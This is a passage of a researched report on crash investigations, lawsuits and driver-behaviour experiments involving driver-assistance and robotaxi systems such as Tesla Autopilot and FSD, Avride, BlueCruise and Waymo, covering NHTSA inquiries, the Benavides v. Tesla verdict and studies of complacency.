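On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the main inquiry, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars that fell into the same three groups. Owners had to opt in to part of the update, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

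Twenty crashes in about four months, or about five a month, is not obviously worse than before. NHTSA counted 216 relevant crashes in the last year of the main inquiry, or about 17 a month. However, the 20 crashes were grounds for opening a query, not a full count, and nobody outside Tesla knows how far the updated cars had travelled.

NHTSA's own tests are more informative because they compared the old and new software directly. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA staff found no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This result covers only one situation, but it is important because a driver can cover the camera to avoid monitoring. NHTSA appears not to have closed the query.

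### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers on city streets as well as highways, but it is still a Level 2 system. It relies entirely on cameras. When its software detects no vehicle ahead, the road may be clear, or glare or dust may have obscured the image. A safe system has to distinguish these cases because it needs to warn the driver only in the second.

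Tesla developed software for this purpose, called degradation detection, when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. In October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA began examining whether the software worked. The agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. By then it covered about 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal, and NHTSA planned to look at six more that might be related.

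NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains the upgrade. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes of the same kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A last-moment warning is of little use. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph towards a stopped vehicle, and the driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs about 105 metres to stop, a distance it covers in just under four seconds at its original speed. With less warning than that, the driver could make the crash less severe but not prevent it, and may be unable to see the stopped vehicle through the same fog.

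Tesla began work on an improved version of the software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. Tesla had also said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals eliminated the problem with glare.

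Bringing back radar might help, since radar works in fog and could detect an object that the camera misses. But the Delray Beach car had radar, and its automatic emergency braking still failed because the camera and radar detections did not match. When it opened the analysis, NHTSA focused on the requirement that the system recognise when its cameras are impaired and warn the driver in time. It has not concluded that relying on cameras alone is a defect.

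An engineering analysis typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. No recall over visibility appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Other inquiries into driving software

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another FSD inquiry into traffic violations, such as driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes. It covers nearly three million cars and began with more than 50 reports, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. Unlike the visibility inquiry, it may include cases with no perception failure, because a car can detect a red light correctly and still drive through it.

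The agency also opened its own inquiry into Ford's BlueCruise after the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. The inquiry could matter more to current owners than the NTSB's recommendations, because it could lead to a recall of cars already on the road.

Crashes into stopped vehicles also led NHTSA to investigate openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that people add to cars made by other companies. The five crashes killed three people and injured 11, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). Neither the car's manufacturer nor comma.ai designed the combined system, which makes it harder to say who should have foreseen its limits.

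Regulators can open an inquiry without a reported crash. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three video links as supporting evidence and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

Some inquiries end without a recall. NHTSA investigated complaints that Teslas braked suddenly at higher speeds with nothing in the way, and closed the case because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists. Uber and Ford both argued that false alarms are dangerous enough to justify a system that responds less readily to real obstacles, but at least in these Teslas, false alarms had caused little demonstrated harm.

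#### Avride's lane changes

Avride, which develops automated driving systems, tests its cars in Texas with an operator in the driver's seat and has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber since December 2025. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26003, after 16 crashes, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

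Avride filed a recall covering 223 vehicles in August. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". FSD in fog raised a similar concern. In both cases, the software could be wrong without detecting the error, so the person supervising it got little or no warning. Avride acknowledged that its operators might not have had enough time to intervene. Uber had relied on its operator in Tempe in much the same way, although that operator had more time.

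Avride made the main repair before the recall, restricting lane changes in a series of updates that reached all affected cars by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its inquiry. A further update, which warns the operator of a possible collision, was due to reach the whole fleet by the end of August.

The recall also covers only sideways manoeuvres. NHTSA had asked about cars failing to slow for vehicles ahead and cars hitting stationary objects, and the recall report does not explain either problem. Avride has said its incidents per mile have fallen steadily, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. That would be useful evidence if the company published the mileage. NHTSA appears to have kept the evaluation open.

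### The crash-reporting order

Most of these inquiries depend on Standing General Order 2021-01, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. It requires named companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A system may switch off just before a crash, as Autopilot often did at emergency scenes, and without the 30-second window a company could attribute such a crash to the driver alone.

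NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Five days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |

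Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The amendment also ended the requirement to report Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did little about under-reporting. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025.

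The biggest gap in the crash counts is that companies do not learn of every crash, as the BlueCruise crashes showed. Tesla receives automatic data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or a similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of from the cars' wireless data.

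Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three fields an outsider would most need to understand a crash: the software version, the written description, and whether the car was within its operational design domain. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly total, and withheld all three fields for the four fatal ones. He matched the remaining details to police and news reports. In one of the four, a Tesla turned left across the path of a motorcycle in Maryland, and three people died.

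*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further matches. This work has made public a link to automation that the official records obscured, but it cannot show what the software did. Tesla's monthly total rose from 135 in March to 236 in July, but the increase is hard to interpret because more people may have been using the system.

### The accelerator in Katy, Texas

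Reports can also include crashes that the automation did not cause. After a crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver said the car had been driving itself, but recorded data showed the accelerator fully pressed.

Both statements could be partly true. In a Tesla, pressing the accelerator overrides the system's chosen speed, but the system may keep steering. The driver could have made the car speed up while believing that it was in control. The data are strong evidence about the pedal, but they cannot show why the driver pressed it.

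Drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake. In December 2026, NHTSA rejected claims of sudden acceleration in 2.2 million Teslas and attributed the incidents to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, according to AutoSpies' *Feds Slam The Door On Tesla Sudden Acceleration Claims* (2026). That decision makes driver error in Katy more plausible than a car accelerating by itself, though it does not establish what happened there.

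Under the reporting order, a driver's allegation is enough to give a company notice of a crash, even if the company hasn't checked it. This is sensible for an early-warning system, because waiting for proof would delay every report. But raw counts therefore mix software failures with mistaken accounts and crashes that another driver caused. NHTSA set aside about half of the 956 Autopilot crashes it examined after looking more closely.

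### From crash counts to crash rates

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that companies do not have to report their mileage or the number of cars they operate. It also warns that the data may not represent all crashes.

NHTSA found that a hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 54 per cent of the frontal crashes it measured. This figure cannot show how often Autopilot drivers fail to respond to a visible hazard, because the sample includes only crashes and nobody recorded how many times drivers saw a hazard and braked. Defect investigators can do without that count because they need to show that a design creates an unreasonable risk, not how its overall record compares with human driving.

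Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99 per cent). They also had significantly fewer crashes causing suspected serious injury, and their crash rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the 11 crash types studied.

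The researchers worked for Waymo, and the human figures are less certain because people don't report every minor crash. Still, an effect this large would be hard to explain by under-reporting alone, especially for serious injuries. The result is good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers on those roads.

Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. A fleet with a death rate of *r* per mile has about an e^(−*rn*) chance of driving *n* miles without a death, so it must drive about 3/*r* miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below *r*. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles, nearly five times the distance in the Waymo study.

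The evidence for partial automation is weaker. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Highway Loss Data Institute studied Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. The benefit of automatic emergency braking, however, is well established. Insurance claims data avoid some of the gaps in the data collected under the reporting order because insurers know how many cars they cover. But insurers usually know only that a car has partial automation, not whether it was on, so a small benefit or harm could go unnoticed.

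A low average crash rate can also hide a serious fault in an uncommon situation. Waymo had to recall its software over school buses despite its good record at intersections. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state after some of them drove into an active construction closure. The department called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026). Robotaxis drive a tiny share of their miles through construction closures, so even a car that mishandled many of them could have a lower overall crash rate than human drivers.

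## Criminal and civil courts: who was convicted and who paid

NHTSA can make a manufacturer repair its cars, but punishing a driver or compensating a victim's family is left to the courts. After the crashes in Tempe, in Philadelphia and in Gardena, California, prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat. In the most important civil case, over a Tesla crash in Florida, a jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, but Tesla was still ordered to pay about $243 million.

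In most civil suits, a plaintiff can win damages by showing negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonable person would. The plaintiff usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. To convict someone over a road death, prosecutors usually have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person was reckless, meaning they knew about a serious risk and took it anyway, or extremely negligent.

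### The operator in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg died in Maricopa County, but the County Attorney's office there had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, so it passed the decision on whether to charge the company to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert analyse what the operator could have seen, because the video of the collision was probably misleading.

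Polk's decision not to charge Uber came eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on the company's safety culture, so she may not have known everything the Board found. Prosecutors did not charge Uber after the Board reported either.

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. In Arizona, negligent homicide requires proof that the defendant caused a death. Endangerment requires recklessness, but prosecutors need to prove only a substantial risk of harm. Because of the plea, the court did not have to decide how far her inattention, rather than Uber's decisions, had caused the death.

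At the hearing, the prosecutor said the operator had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defence argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a messaging programme for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee, while *The Voice* played on her own phone on the passenger seat. That would make Uber partly responsible for the distraction. But she had told the NTSB that she was attending to the car's tablet, and no trial tested either account.

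### Drivers using partial automation

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. California prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. The case was believed to be the first US felony case against a driver using partial automation, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023).

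The driver, who faced more than seven years in prison, pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He was sentenced to two years' probation, with 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service and 100 hours of community service, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. In December 2023, the same week as Tesla's Autopilot recall, he was also ordered to pay $23,000 in restitution (Fortune, 2023).

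Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, considered two arguments in the case sound: that people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, and that there was no evidence this driver had meant to kill anyone. The estranged wife of one victim thought probation was too lenient and blamed both the driver and Tesla. The families of both victims sued the driver and the company.

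The deaths in the Philadelphia case are harder to blame on automation because the driver had been drinking. Her charges include homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence and involuntary manslaughter. In March 2026, the case had no trial date, according to Newsday (2026). Her lawyer has pointed out that Pennsylvania law requires "that the DUI caused the homicide", according to IMPO's *Philadelphia Woman Driving Partially Automated Mustang Mach-E Charged After Deadly Crash*. The defense could therefore argue that BlueCruise's failure to brake caused the deaths.

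That argument looks weak. The NTSB listed alcohol impairment first in its probable cause, and a crash can have more than one legal cause, so a flaw in the car would not automatically clear the driver. The state police also said that no partly automated car should be left to drive alone. But the Tempe and Gardena cases both ended in pleas, so neither court ruled on whether predictable complacency should reduce a driver's guilt.

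### Why companies rarely face charges

Polk did not give her reasons, so they can only be inferred from how the law works. One possible reason is the evidence, since the Tempe operator's lapse was on video, whereas Uber's failings were spread over many decisions and people. In many states, prosecutors seeking to convict a company of such a crime must also show that senior managers authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct, but each manager at Uber may have known about only one weakened safeguard.

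Drivers also have clearer legal duties than companies. Traffic law requires them to stop at a red light, but no federal standard required Uber to leave Volvo's emergency braking on or Tesla to keep Autopilot off roads with cross traffic. A company can also blame the crash on the driver's inattention. Indiana did prosecute Ford for reckless homicide over the design of the Pinto's fuel tank, but a jury acquitted the company in 1980.

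Federal prosecutors did bring a case against Cruise, but over a false report rather than the pedestrian's injuries. A false report is much easier to prove than a reckless design, because prosecutors can compare a single document with what the company knew. These difficulties of proof explain the pattern of convictions, but they don't show that companies deserve less blame. They also make Elish's moral crumple zone more serious in a criminal court, where the person nearest the machine may go to prison.

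### Benavides v. Tesla

After dark on 25 April 2019, a man was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road. The system limited its own speed to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone during a call and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

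Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. The driver had settled with them separately and was not a defendant. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph.

#### What the car detected

The car had detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). It gave no audible warning of them and did not brake, although its collision warning and automatic emergency braking could work at up to 90 mph. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert. The car was then about 46 metres from the Tahoe. Decelerating at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 55 metres to stop, even if the driver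 had reacted instantly.

It's less clear that the car should have braked by itself. Tesla had designed its automatic emergency braking (AEB) for objects in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was parked off the road, beyond the junction. The driver was also pressing the accelerator. A message 66 seconds before the crash had told him that cruise control would not brake while he did this, but the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled AEB. Even Alan Moore, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, never firmly concluded that AEB should have activated.

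#### The recovered data

The two sides also fought over the crash data. A forensic expert for the plaintiffs recovered data Tesla had said it did not have, and Tesla called this a mistake, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said the judge had found neither bad faith nor harm to the plaintiffs' case. It argued that she should have kept the whole dispute from the jury because the plaintiffs' lawyers used it to suggest a cover-up.

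Tesla is right that a dispute over records proves nothing about how safely a car was designed, but this one shows how much a family may depend on the company it is suing. Even the NTSB, with its legal powers, needed Ford's help to read BlueCruise data.

#### What the driver expected

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's marketing had led the driver to trust Autopilot too much. In a video, Tesla had said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". In 2016, chief executive Elon Musk said the car's radar would brake for anything dense, even "an alien spaceship". Two days before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

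Little evidence connects these statements to this driver. Nothing showed that he had seen that video or heard Musk's remarks, and he said Musk had not influenced his purchase. He had probably watched other videos, including one of people driving without their hands on the wheel. He testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle but knew it was his job to notice stop signs and stay in control.

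A driver can accept responsibility in principle and still expect the car to protect him if he looks away for a moment. Stempel (2025) reported that the judge, Beth Bloom, relied on that expectation when she ruled in June 2025 that the driver's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible.

### What the plaintiffs had to prove

Bloom dismissed claims that the car had been badly manufactured and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented it. Two claims, defective design and failure to warn, went to trial. Both were strict liability claims, so the plaintiffs had to prove that a defect helped cause their injuries, but not that Tesla had been careless.

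The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) explains Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Under either test, courts judge the car by what was technically possible when it was made.

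The plaintiffs alleged three design defects:

| Alleged defect | Evidence for the plaintiffs | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads | The manual reserved Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads, but it engaged on this county road | The driver could have sped and dropped his phone without Autopilot |
| Weak driver monitoring | Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in three months for inattention | Nobody showed that stricter monitoring would have changed his behaviour |
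| No automatic braking | The car had detected the Tahoe | No car sold in 2019 would have braked for an object outside its lane in this way |

The monitoring claim seems the strongest. After a lockout, the driver could shift into Park and back into Drive, then use Autopilot again. He had already been locked out once on his final trip, and one more chime would have locked him out again. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, thought the stricter lockouts in Tesla's 2023 recall would "probably" have kept him from using Autopilot that day. She conceded that he might have been distracted anyway, but a driver who has to steer has a more immediate reason to look up.

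Tesla and the Chamber argued that these safeguards were not industry custom in 2019 and that no comparable car had all of them. But safeguards can be feasible without being customary, as Cadillac's earlier camera-based monitoring shows.

A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the maker did not adequately warn of dangers that were not obvious. Tesla cited its on-screen messages and pages of warnings in the manual. Bloom let the claim proceed partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual stored on the car's touchscreen. This claim is weaker than the one about monitoring because the driver already knew he had to watch the road and had ignored many warnings.

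### From $129 million to $243 million

On 1 August 2025, the jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Under comparative fault, jurors assign each party a percentage of the responsibility. The percentages reflect the jurors' judgment of how far each party fell short, not a formula. The NTSB ranks causes but does not divide responsibility in this way.

Jurors valued the losses at $129 million, of which $59 million was for Benavides Leon's death and $70 million for Angulo, according to the car-buying site CarPro. In Florida, a defendant generally pays only its own share:

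| | Benavides Leon | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $59.0m | $70.0m | $129.0m |
| Driver's 67 per cent | $39.5m | $46.9m | $86.4m |
| Tesla's 33 per cent | $19.5m | $23.1m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200.0m |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6m |

The Express Tribune (2025) reported that the driver will not pay the $86.4 million because he was not a defendant. He had earlier settled for an undisclosed sum. Punitive damages, which punish rather than compensate, make up 82 per cent of what Tesla owes. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

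It mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that in most states, a driver found 67 per cent at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla for his own injuries. A design could therefore cost a manufacturer millions if it harms a bystander, even though an owner injured by the same design might collect nothing.

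### The appeal

Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, and the case was apparently still undecided in early December 2026.

Much of the appeal concerns the $200 million in punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence before a jury may award them. Before the trial, Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit, according to Fortune (2025).

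A Florida appeals court, however, had rejected punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, a suit over the Delray Beach crash, which happened less than eight weeks before the one in Key Largo. The court cited evidence that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that supports free enterprise, argues that the same reasoning applies to the Key Largo case. This may be Tesla's best argument, because federal courts must follow Florida law in such cases. The plaintiffs' best answer may be the 23 lockouts, which gave Tesla a record of the driver's misuse of Autopilot.

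The foundation also argues that punitive damages are wrong when somebody else bears most of the fault. This argument is less persuasive, because the jury's percentages compare Tesla's fault with that of an exceptionally careless driver and do not measure how badly Tesla behaved.

Three states, Florida, Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The effect depends on which compensatory figure counts. Three times the full $129 million is more than the jury awarded, so a limit would reduce the award only if it applied to Tesla's share:

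| Punitive damages | Amount | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| As awarded | $200.0m | $242.6m |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| None | $0 | $42.6m |

Tesla and its supporters warn that the verdict will discourage companies from adding safety features. That is plausible for automatic braking, because of the risk of false alarms. The argument is weaker for Autopilot, because the safety benefit of partial automation is unproven. Tesla could have kept Autopilot off certain roads, or locked out drivers who repeatedly misused it, without removing emergency braking.

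### Cases that Tesla won or settled

Juries had sided with Tesla before. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury cleared it in a suit over a non-fatal Autopilot crash. That autumn, it won the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault*). The driver in that case had been drinking.

Tesla settled with the family of the Mountain View driver for an undisclosed sum just before trial, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Evidence that he was playing a phone game would have helped Tesla's defense, but Autopilot had steered him towards the barrier, and California lets people recover part of their losses even when they are mostly at fault. Because of the settlement, no jury weighed his phone use against Autopilot's steering. Verdicts are a poor guide to how often Tesla pays, because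 they leave out settlements.

### Rules that settle the question in advance

Britain has tried to decide who is responsible before such cases reach court. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car, called the "user-in-charge", is not guilty of offences arising from how the car drives itself, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They must still insure the car and, when it signals them to take over, do so by the end of a set warning period. A regulator can fine the company behind the technology or suspend its authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime, for senior managers as well as the company.

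The immunity would not have protected any of the drivers prosecuted in the United States. Autopilot and BlueCruise need constant supervision, so they would not qualify as self-driving, and neither would a test car that relies on a safety operator. The Act's restrictions on misleading marketing are more relevant to those systems. The government plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so drivers cannot rely on the immunity yet.

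A separate British law from 2018 governs compensation. The insurer of a listed self-driving car pays the victim first and may then reclaim the money from whoever was at fault. A family like Benavides Leon's would not have to prove a design defect before being paid, though again only if the car counted as self-driving.

California has dealt with the narrower problem that police had nobody to ticket when a robotaxi with no human driver broke a traffic law. Since July 2026, state law has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The law sets no fine for the notice itself, so enforcement depends on the department's control over permits, a power it has already used against Cruise and Waymo.

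## Experiments on what drivers expect the car to see and whom people blame

Investigators and jurors have compared the drivers in these crashes with an attentive person who would have acted in time. Researchers can test how realistic that comparison is by sending dozens of drivers towards the same obstacle and recording when each one looks and acts. In other experiments, people read about a crash and rate how much they blame the driver and the machine.

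### Why people miss rare failures

Much of the research on complacency comes from aviation and process control. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices become complacent, and practice alone does not prevent it. People also tend to notice a smaller share of a machine's failures when it seldom fails. Someone who has found nothing wrong for hours has little reason to keep checking, and people often respond very poorly to the first failure after a long faultless run.

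Looking away from a reliable machine can be reasonable, but a driver's own experience is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Someone who has watched a car slow correctly for 100 vehicles can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 3 per cent of the time. Even if Uber's software had made no mistakes on the Tempe operator's 73 automated laps, she could have concluded with the same confidence only that it failed on fewer than about 4 per cent of laps. She would also have learned little from those laps about situations that had not come up.

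### Drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides some of the best evidence on how drivers respond to such a failure. On a test track near Gothenburg, 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automated driving, sat behind the wheel of an XC90 that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. The car ahead then swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag when the XC90 was about three seconds, or 60 metres, from the obstacle. This was a cut-out like the one in Culver City, although the drivers could also briefly see the obstacle from a bend a few seconds earlier.

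In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers to supervise the car but gave them no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road, or closed their eyes, for more than eight seconds at a time, and one did so for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The researchers had programmed the car to brake for the obstacle, and only one driver steered before the car braked.

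The other two experiments involved 76 drivers, and this time the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Drivers who looked away too much got reminders to watch the road. Sixteen drivers had read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their duty to intervene. The other 60 were told during half an hour of training that the car could not detect objects on the road. Half of those 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

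| Preparation | Hands on the wheel | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Optional | Rubbish bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Optional | Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Optional | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Required | Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Required | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. With so few people, the true rate for drivers like these could be between about 19 and 39 per cent, and the differences between the groups are too small to support firm conclusions. But neither the training nor the hands-on rule came close to preventing these crashes. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed under that rule had their hands on the wheel beforehand.

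Many of those who crashed explained that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. One said, "At first I thought, no it might handle this." A person driving an ordinary car knows that nobody else will brake, so recognising a hazard leads almost directly to acting, but a person supervising automation also has to predict whether the car will respond. Half an hour of smooth driving suggests to them that it will, regardless of what they were told in training.

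A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake can run out of room to stop. At 70 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 46 metres, which is enough to stop before an obstacle 60 metres away. If the driver first waits one second, only about 41 metres remain, and the driver can avoid the obstacle only by steering.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the recordings of the same 76 drivers. Those who crashed generally responded later at every step, from showing surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed, but the researchers asked about trust after the event, when a driver who had just hit something might have cited trust as an explanation.

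Many of the drivers who crashed in the study had their eyes on the obstacle, as summaries often report, but drivers who crashed were also more likely to have looked away. Among the 60 trained drivers, about six of the 16 who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash.

The experiment also had no group that drove the same course by hand, so it cannot show how many of these crashes the automation caused. The participants knew they were in a study, with researchers in the car and obstacles that could not hurt them. Two of the five drivers who crashed in the second experiment said they had chosen not to intervene, but they might have intervened on a public road.

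Even so, the results help explain some of the real crashes. The driver in the Key Largo case testified that he knew he had to stay in control and that he expected his Tesla to stop for a parked vehicle. Many of the trained drivers on the track apparently held both beliefs, although the two seem contradictory. The results also suggest that investigators may overestimate what an attentive supervisor can do if they assume the supervisor will react like someone driving by hand. This matters most when a hazard appears suddenly, as it may have in Philadelphia, and much less at Williston, where the truck could have been in view for about ten seconds. Even with three seconds, most of the drivers on the track avoided the obstacle.

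### Names and dashboard displays

Drivers may have expectations of a system before they use it. For *What's in a name* (2020), Teoh surveyed 2,005 US drivers by telephone in 2018 about the names of five Level 2 systems. Each person answered questions about two of the names, knowing nothing else about the systems. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 per cent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or less for each of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist". Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

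The survey supports Christopher Hart's and NHTSA's suspicion that the name misleads people. It isolates the name's effect fairly well, although some respondents may have recognised the name as Tesla's and remembered what they had heard about the company. It cannot show how long the effect lasts once somebody owns the car. The Culver City driver, for example, was inattentive despite knowing the system's general limits.

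Dashboard displays could correct false expectations by showing what the car has detected, but drivers may misread them. In a second study described by IIHS, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes E-Class. Nearly all could tell when cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead. Most struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away to be detected, and a short orientation on the icons did not help. This matters because a driver most needs to act when the system is missing something.

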